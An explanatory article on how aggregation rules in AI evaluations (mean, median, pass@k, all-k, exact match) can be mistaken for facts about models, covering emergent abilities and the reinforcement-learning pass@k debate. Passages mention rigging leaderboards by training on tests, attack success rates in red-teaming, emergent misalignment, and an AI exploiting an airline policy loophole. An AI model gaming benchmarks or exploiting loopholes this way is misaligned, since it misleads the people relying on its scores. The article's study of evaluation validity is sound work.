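# How the choice of averaging, voting or error measure in AI evaluations gets mistaken for a fact about the model

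## From thousands of results to one score

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built on one, by giving it a set of tasks, recording what it does and scoring the outcome. Developers use evaluations to choose between versions of a model and to decide whether a new one is safe to release; customers, researchers and regulators use them to compare models. Even a small evaluation produces too many separate results to take in, so evaluators combine them into one number, such as "62% correct", or one curve, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. Examples include taking the mean, the median, the best of several attempts or a majority vote.

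Two ways of scoring the same results can rank two models in opposite orders, or make the same model look safe under one and dangerous under the other. People often report this effect of the scoring method as a discovery about the model.

### What an evaluation records

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as whatever scores the attempt. The grader, or judge, may be a person, a piece of code or another AI model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one trial and incorrectly in the next. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. Some also vary the wording of the prompt, or test several copies of a model trained from different random starting points, known as seeds.

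*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses records of 80 attempts per task. One of its test sets has 3,600 science questions, which gives 288,000 results for a single model.

The per-task success rate, p_i, is the chance that one attempt by the model succeeds on task number i. Nobody observes p_i directly, so it has to be estimated from the verdicts on individual attempts. If the model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 5, the estimate is 0.6. The rate also depends on the prompt, the tools and the software around the model, so it describes the whole set-up and not the model alone. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), for example, reports how often an agent got stuck as a property of the tested configuration.

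### The common rules

Most familiar scores are different functions of the same collection of per-task rates. If attempts at a task are independent of each other, the main ones are:

- The mean, also called the one-shot rate or pass@1: the average of p_i over the tasks.
- The median: the middle value when the p_i stand in order of size.
- pass@k: the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.
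- The all-k rate, written pass^k in some papers: the share of tasks on which every one of k attempts succeeds, which is the average of p_i^k.
- The majority vote, also reported as cons@k or maj@k: the model answers k times and only its most frequent answer counts.

The rule is often a line in a configuration file. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can reduce the scores from repeated attempts at a task to their mean, median, most common score, pass@k or all-k rate. Here the median is the middle score among the attempts at one task, whereas in the list above it is the middle rate among the tasks. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect takes the mean over repeated attempts unless the user picks something else, and its headline number is by default the first metric listed. An evaluator who lists the standard error before the accuracy could therefore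 get the standard error as the headline.

In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a reported score is an estimate of. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows the term from guidelines for clinical trials and splits it into four parts: the population of cases, the way evaluators obtain and handle the data, the metric for a single case, and the aggregation over cases. Changing any of these changes what the score estimates. One of the paper's examples concerns the population. On a test of following formatting instructions, the small language model Llama 2 7B beat Mistral 7B on easy questions (88% to 80%) but lost on hard ones (36% to 45%). Mistral leads by half a point overall if half the questions are easy, but Llama leads by almost four points if three quarters are.

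Even a plain mean can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Test results can establish that two models differ in accuracy on the benchmark but leave open whether they differ on the wider set.

People mostly use such scores to support claims about a model's capabilities or its propensities. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions and in a stated number of attempts. A propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way under stated conditions, such as flattering the user or taking a forbidden shortcut. Psychometricians use more demanding definitions. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) treat a capability as a hidden quantity that explains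 success across many tasks, where more is always better. They treat a propensity as a systematic tendency that can cause failure when it is either too strong or too weak. They also warn that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test.

Safety assessments need to cover both capability and propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that evaluators cannot judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm without assessing the system's propensity to use it. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice also requires AI providers to examine propensities. A general capability score is a poor substitute for a propensity score. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' standing on a widely used measure of general language ability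 and their safety in its own tests.

### Two models with the same average

Two imaginary models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A has a 0.4 chance of succeeding on each task. Model B always succeeds on four of the tasks and always fails the other six. The evaluators know these rates exactly, so luck doesn't affect the scores.

| Aggregation rule | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
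| Mean (one-shot rate) | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
| Median of the per-task rates | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| pass@10 | 1 − 0.6^10 = 0.994 | 0.4 | A |
| All-4 rate | 0.4^4 = 0.026 | 0.4 | B |

B does the same thing every time, so repeating a task doesn't change its score. Repetition can greatly raise or lower A's score, depending on the scoring rule. A will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, so it scores well if one success is enough. It rarely succeeds four times in a row, so it scores badly if all four attempts must succeed.

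The mean doesn't show how much p_i varies from task to task. For two attempts, the all-2 rate equals the mean squared plus the variance of the p_i, and pass@2 equals 1 − (1 − mean)² minus that variance. A has no variance, so its all-2 rate is 0.16 and its pass@2 is 0.64. B has a variance of 0.24, so both are 0.4.

Which model is better depends on how it will be used. A programmer who can run the tests and throw away failed attempts would prefer A. A company that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised would prefer B, provided it can limit the agent to the four tasks B can do. Anthropic gives much the same advice, recommending pass@k for tools where one success is enough and the all-k rate for agents whose users depend on consistency.

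The example is artificial, but NIST describes a milder version of it in real data. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and performance varied more between questions, as with B. The fallacy questions were closer to A. Extra attempts would probably help more on the fallacy questions, but the averages don't show this difference.

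An evaluator who runs each task only once cannot tell A from B with any confidence, since each succeeds about four times in ten. The formulas still return scores, but the scores are biased. If A's observed zeros and ones are used in place of the p_i, the all-4 rate and pass@10 both come out at 0.4 on average, while their true values are 0.026 and 0.994. Tironi and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which using raw success shares makes the all-k rate too high and the average of pass@1 to pass@k too low. The standard unbiased formulas need at least k attempts per task. With fewer, evaluators have to fit a statistical model of how the p_i are distributed.

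### The same table with harmful acts

The same table could count harmful acts instead of successes. The ten tasks would then be ten situations in which a model might, for instance, delete files it should leave alone. The numbers would stay the same, but lower scores would be better.

The two models are equally dangerous by the mean. B is much safer by pass@10 (0.4 against 0.994), which suits an attacker who can try each request ten times. B also looks completely safe by the median. A is safer by the all-4 rate (0.026 against 0.4), which is the relevant measure if real damage takes four failures in a row.

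Even the probability of "at least one harmful act in ten attempts" can depend on how the attempts are spread across situations. If all ten are at one situation picked at random, the probability is 0.994 for A and 0.4 for B. If there is one attempt at each of the ten situations, it is still 0.994 for A but rises to 1 for B, which always does harm in its four bad situations.

The comparison also depends on the mix of situations, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn about. If B's four bad situations make up 1% of real use, B does harm in 1% of uses, while A does harm in 40% whatever the mix. A developer who finds those four situations can also block them, but A has no comparable situations to block.

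### The error

Someone mistakes an effect of the summary for a fact about the model when they make a claim about the model without naming the rule used to summarize the results, and another defensible rule applied to the same results would change the claim.

"Model A is more capable than Model B" meets all three. "A solves 99% of these tasks within ten attempts, and B solves 40%" does not, because the rule is in the sentence and readers can decide whether ten attempts resembles their own situation. A defensible rule is one that fits some use or threat that the claim covers. This excludes arbitrary rules that anyone could invent to reverse a ranking, such as counting only the score on task seven.

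*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies measurement theory to attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack was judged to have got the model to comply. It finds that such claims go wrong in the step from describing results to evaluating attacks. Reporting that one attack scored 0.65 and another 0.4 describes what happened, but calling the first attack superior is an evaluative claim, which requires that the two estimands (the quantities the scores are meant to estimate) be worth comparing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about harm rates, which change with the way testers provoke the model, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind or the sampling, even when the model stays the same.

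*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case in which one model scored 100.0% on a test called CTI-RCM. The scoring software had accepted only two of the model's 1,000 answers as valid, and both were correct. If the invalid answers counted as failures, the score would be 0.2%. Leaving out invalid answers can be reasonable when the aim is to measure knowledge apart from formatting, but two answers are too few for that. A reader told only that the model was "perfect on CTI-RCM" would not know that the invalid answers had been left out.

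Many claims hold up when the rule for combining scores changes. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long texts, combines three category scores per model, and its ranking of 26 models is almost the same under arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests models on financial tasks, replaced the mean of nine metrics with their median, and only one pair among 13 models changed places, in the middle of the table. Among the rules tried, the choice had little effect on these rankings, but it can have a larger effect on the scores themselves. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 70 from the arithmetic mean and 54 from the harmonic mean (*ATLAS* prints 50.6, but its formula gives 54).

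### Noise, faulty judges and leaked questions

Scores also mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with the aggregation rule, and the remedies are different.

Sampling noise is the most familiar problem. Testing Model A once on each of the ten tasks would give a mean of 0.4, give or take about 0.15. Intervals in real evaluations can be just as wide. Tironi and colleagues got 95% intervals of 25 to 30 percentage points with 30 competition mathematics problems and five attempts at each. More attempts narrow the confidence interval around the mean, but even a narrow interval doesn't show whether the mean is the right measure. A thousand attempts per task would estimate A's mean on those ten tasks to within about 0.005, but the median, pass@10 and the all-4 rate would still give conflicting comparisons of A and B.

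A judge's errors affect individual results before anyone aggregates them. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both comply with half of all harmful requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. This can happen because a judge can miss successes or count failures as successes, and the balance between these mistakes can differ between systems. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. With 76% and 16%, it is 0.46. Capability tests can also misgrade results. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The company also advises that when a frontier model never succeeds in a hundred attempts, the most likely cause is a broken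 task. That alone would be reason to check the tasks behind Model B's six zeros.

If benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. This raises the p_i themselves, so every rule that rewards success can give an inflated score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers for this reason.

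### Why no rule is neutral

Using the plain mean is a choice, even though it may not seem like one. The mean is the chance of success for somebody who draws one task at random, with each task equally likely, and tries it once. Few users or attackers are in that position.

Other rules can also mislead. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out what a developer must do to get a model to the top of a leaderboard by training on the tests. Training on any test with room for improvement helps if models are ranked by their mean score, but if they are ranked by their median, it helps only on tests where the developer can raise the model's score above the best rival's median. The same property of the median makes genuine progress look uneven. For example, if Model B learned two more tasks, its mean would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, while its median would rise from 0 to 1.

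Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to argue that rescoring or aggregating results cannot add evidence beyond what the raw results contain. A summary can at best keep what matters for its purpose. NIST accordingly holds that no single formula suits every evaluation and that evaluators must choose one based on their goals.

Summaries are necessary because nobody can decide whether to release a model by reading 288,000 verdicts, and a mean of 0.4 is true of both A and B. The mistake is to infer from that mean that A and B are "equally capable" or "equally safe" without specifying the number of attempts and the mix of tasks.

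## All-or-nothing scoring and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Many benchmarks give no credit for individual tokens and mark the whole answer right or wrong. The strictest version, exact match, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. All-or-nothing scoring is also an aggregation rule, but it applies within a single answer, before any averaging over tasks.

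Suppose each token has a chance q of being correct, independently of the others, and the answer has L tokens. The chance that the whole answer is correct is then q^L. The all-k rate has the same form, with attempts in place of tokens. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Per-token accuracy q | Exact match, q^10 | Average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
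| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three wrong tokens per answer but adds only 11 percentage points to exact match. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many wrong tokens but adds 49 points. For a series of improving models, a plot of exact match will therefore show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, while a plot of wrong tokens in the same answers will show a decline from the start.

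### Emergent abilities

By 2022 researchers had found many tasks on which scores stayed flat as models grew, then climbed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

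Word in Context, a test of word meanings, provides another example of a misleading flat curve. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the test, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had proposed.

This matters for safety because a dangerous ability could appear in the same way. If small models show no sign of it, testing them gives no warning.

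Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks, they also found that the cross-entropy loss improved among small models whose scores were flat. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct text. But they thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

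### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) give a testable model of how all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. They start from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls smoothly as models grow. If a model gives each correct token probability q, its loss per token is −log q, and its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is exp(−L × loss). This exact-match score stays near zero while the total loss on the answer is large, and reaches 37% when that total falls to 1. An answer twice as long needs half the loss per token to get the same score, so the ability to produce longer answers seems to appear only in larger models. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false, but the resulting curves look much like the published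 ones.

They then tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact scoring, performance jumped when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. Since the outputs were identical, the difference had to come from the scoring.

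Detecting a low success rate with exact match also takes a larger test. A model with a true success rate of 0.001 will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so a reader may conclude that it cannot do the task at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on both kinds of arithmetic. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as q^L implies.

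They could not query most other models, so they used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. It doesn't require a series of correct tokens, but it does have a threshold, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score from 0 to 1. LaMDA's jumps under this metric disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

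The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. The rescoring experiments are better evidence because they change only the metric.

In a final test, the researchers deliberately produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly when scored by mean squared error. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that read handwritten digits or characters showed a similar jump when they had to classify a whole set correctly to get any credit.

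In a caption in their preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that researchers' metrics "created" emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote that the choice of metric can explain the observations, without any need for fundamental changes in the models. The published wording is easier to defend, because showing that a smooth process could produce a curve doesn't show that it did. Even in the preprint, they said they were not claiming to prove that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

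### Is partial credit worth anything?

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, replied in a personal blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use in testing whether a model can add. For example, if each digit is a token, edit distance puts 37 and 98 equally far from 38, because each needs one replacement.

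Wei also disputes that softer metrics always remove the jump. On an International Phonetic Alphabet transliteration task, the cross-entropy loss had a large kink. Several BIG-Bench metrics that award partial credit still rose sharply, at the same model size as exact match. In some other cases, performance got worse over several model sizes before it shot up, and Wei doubts that any change of metric would smooth this out.

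Wei thought a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the score people care about, but saw no substantial evidence yet that one could. In the 2022 data, nobody could tell from the improving loss when exact match would rise sharply.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply over a short period. Barak agrees that scoring can create the sharp curve, but argues that many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A long chain of reasoning, for example, succeeds only if every step is right. Often nobody knows in advance how to break a task into steps whose success could be measured separately, and then the smooth underlying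 curve doesn't help forecasters.

### Smooth does not mean predictable

Schaeffer and colleagues had described emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. Later work treats these as separate problems.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) side with Wei on the choice of metric, arguing that switching to a smoother one doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score that evaluators want to know about. But they accept the point about test size and take it much further. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to around 100,000 attempts, and estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts. Using it, they found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that an ordinary test would score at zero, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

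The rates roughly followed the form Schaeffer and colleagues had derived, exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to the data. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which the researchers could extend to larger models. They predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test before training it, and missed by 0.05%. This answers Wei's challenge well for this kind of task, without using partial credit.

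The method works only where blind guessing almost never succeeds, which excludes multiple-choice tests. On some tasks, the success rate rose smoothly but accelerated faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggested that this might be because larger models develop several internal mechanisms for the same task, and rejected the idea that several reasoning steps were responsible.

Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, because forecasting a model's accuracy requires predicting the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a model gives 0.4 to the correct option out of four, it gets the question right when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly but misses it when a single wrong option gets all 0.6. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced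 the calculation from probabilities to accuracy in five families of models. On a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of questions. Once the calculation included the wrong options, the figure fell to 40%.

The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it did not solve this problem. It also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and in the 2024 data it tracked compute no better than the probabilities used to calculate it. A metric can therefore give a smoother curve without making the next model's result easier to predict.

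Another approach is to train small models directly on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and use the results to predict when it will appear without that training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) could predict the sudden improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using models with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model to show it. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 2 for two other tasks, which gives little warning when developers increase compute by large factors between models.

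### Thresholds that survive a softer metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of text and plotted their results against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

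Several of the eight tests without a threshold were, like MMLU, multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring alone cannot explain why MMLU has one. Du and colleagues also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained.

Before that point the Brier score did improve, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5. It can halve that score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without learning any answers. An evaluator who took this improvement for growing knowledge of the exam subjects would be wrong.

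Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it cannot serve as a universal warning threshold. But their result rules out the simplest version of the mirage argument, that a softer metric always removes the threshold.

### The average of eighty training runs

The studies so far mostly compare one trained model per size, but two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce models with different abilities. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (first titled "Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities"), Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained between 80 and 250 copies of the same small models to see how much this matters.

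In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, copies of the same model fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the mean accuracy over all copies rose gradually. The most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

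If a researcher trains only one model per size, each model falls into one group or the other by chance. In a similar counting task, with the same data and settings, one seed gave an almost straight line as the models grew and another gave a sudden jump, and either curve could have been published as a finding about scale.

The mean over seeds is smoother, but it can be a score that no single model comes close to. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. They then tested each model on new sentences to see which rule it had learned. Copies with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, most copies scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 56 of 80 six-layer copies scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%, their mean would also be 70%. For a developer about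 to train one model, "a 70% chance of learning the rule" and "a model that gets 70% right" are different forecasts. If the ability were dangerous, the first would be the more useful warning.

This averaging can even reverse a trend. In the counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, while the average among successful copies kept rising. Fewer of the larger models learned to count, but those that did were no worse at it.

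The two groups remained when the researchers scored the addition task by the largest loss on any token instead of by exact match. They also found two groups on MMLU, after resetting the last part of a small pretrained model 80 times and retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group stayed near 0% accuracy because it couldn't produce answers in the required format, while the other reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The loss also showed two groups. Much of the "emergence" here was learning to answer in the right format, which is a real change but a smaller one than acquiring exam knowledge.

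These results weaken both sides of the dispute. Individual models either learn the skill or fail to, so the jump is more than an effect of harsh scoring. But the size at which a single series of models jumps is partly luck. The addition task had a sharp minimum size (three layers or two attention heads, the components that let a model look back at earlier tokens), below which no copy succeeded. Most copies needed to be larger than that, so the published jump would have come at a size well above the smallest at which the skill could be learned.

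Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the point in each training run when the model learned a task. They used saved copies of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each task required the model to predict a single next token, such as the next one in a repeated sequence, so L is 1 and there is nothing to compound. The probability of the correct token still stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never learned, while all ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

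Probability is a curved function of loss, so it could rise steeply even if loss improved more steadily. The researchers also took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the later performance, which is stronger evidence that something changed inside the models. But the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment with dozens of frontier models.

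### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden abilities but not others. Sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. The review also reports that abilities usually appear at similar stages of training across seeds, though some runs differ substantially. The two-way splits that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore not be typical of every skill.

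A model's behaviour can also change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. In "grokking", a small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts solving new ones. Researchers who examined such networks found that the mechanism for the general solution had been growing gradually. Conversely, a smooth average curve can hide sudden changes in learning. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a smooth overall loss curve into the losses on groups of similar examples and found sudden breakthroughs within them. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, trace some jumps to easy and hard questions whose trends at first cancel out.

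The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claim of emergence against other metrics, other subsets of the data, other prompts and evidence about the mechanism. This is harder in safety work, where there is often no graded metric to try. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises this problem for "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on narrow, faulty data seems to suddenly start behaving badly more generally. The AI judges that score such behaviour typically return a yes or a no. A model's answers could therefore get steadily worse for some time before the judge marked any of them as bad, and the change would look sudden in the scores.

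A jump may be important even when the metric creates it. Suppose a cyberattack succeeds only if ten steps in a row go right, with no chance to recover from a mistake. If a model's success rate per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 60%. The change inside the model may be modest, and a score with partial credit would make it look that way, but the defender faces more than five times the risk. For a translation that an editor will correct anyway, the number of wrong words is a more relevant measure, and a jump in exact match would mean little.

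While the success rate per step climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of completing the attack stays at 11% or below, so an evaluator who scores only completed attacks would see little improvement. Scoring the steps as well can warn the defender, because most of the improvement would show up before the attack becomes likely to work.

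## Best of k attempts and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k to argue about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

If a task's success rate is p, then all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

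To estimate pass@k, evaluators run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.78. Using p = 2/10 in the first formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give only 0.67.

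When k equals n, a task's estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a published pass@k curve can therefore depend on one lucky attempt per task.

### Why the curves cross

Suppose a base model has a 0.02 chance of solving each task. After training, it has a 0.8 chance on seven tasks in ten and no chance on the other three.

| Attempts k | Base model | Trained model |
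|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The trained model's score stops rising after a few attempts, and the base model overtakes it at k = 60. Training has made a single attempt 28 times as likely to succeed, but it has also made three tasks in ten impossible for the model.

If the trained model had a 0.001 chance of solving each of those three tasks instead of none, its pass@256 would be 0.77, still far behind, but its pass@10,000 would be almost 1. A few hundred attempts cannot reliably distinguish a task the model can't solve from one it solves very rarely.

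### The claim that training adds no new reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train its reasoning model R1, and many researchers believed that the method taught models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after the training.

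For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images. The largest k was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained model's abilities are bounded by those of the base model.

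They did not use majority voting, which scores only a model's most frequent answer, because it measures what a user would get in practice and they wanted to know what the model could find at all. A correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts loses the vote to a wrong one that appears in 10%, even though the model has evidently found a solution. Other researchers accepted this argument, and *AGPO* (2026) describes pass@k as a widely adopted measure of a model's "reasoning capability boundary".

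It is a good reason for preferring pass@k to voting, but it doesn't say which k marks the boundary.

Some of their other evidence depends less on the shape of the curves. On AIME24, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model missed. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, so the metric does not automatically favour the model with less training.

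Their results were less uniform when they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. They used each algorithm to train the same 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on three sets of problems. At k = 256, the trained model scored higher than the original in 10 of the 18 comparisons, including all six on MATH500, though never by more than 1.2 points. But with longer training, the GRPO-trained model fell behind the original on all three sets. On the held-out problems most like the training data, its pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over the whole run, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

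### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. But 1,024 independent random guesses at each problem would include the right answer for 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%, of the problems. Guessing succeeds even more easily on multiple-choice tests, where 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 to avoid rewarding repeated guessing.

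The 64% shows how weak a test pass@1024 can be. It doesn't measure how much of any model's score is luck, because models don't guess uniformly. But guessing does help a model that spreads its answers widely, as base models usually do.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses, so they read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing therefore cannot explain every crossover, but the AIME24 check covered too few problems to show how much guessing contributed there.

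*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where guessing is a much bigger worry. The answers to one set of probability problems take only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but this is little evidence that it understands probability.

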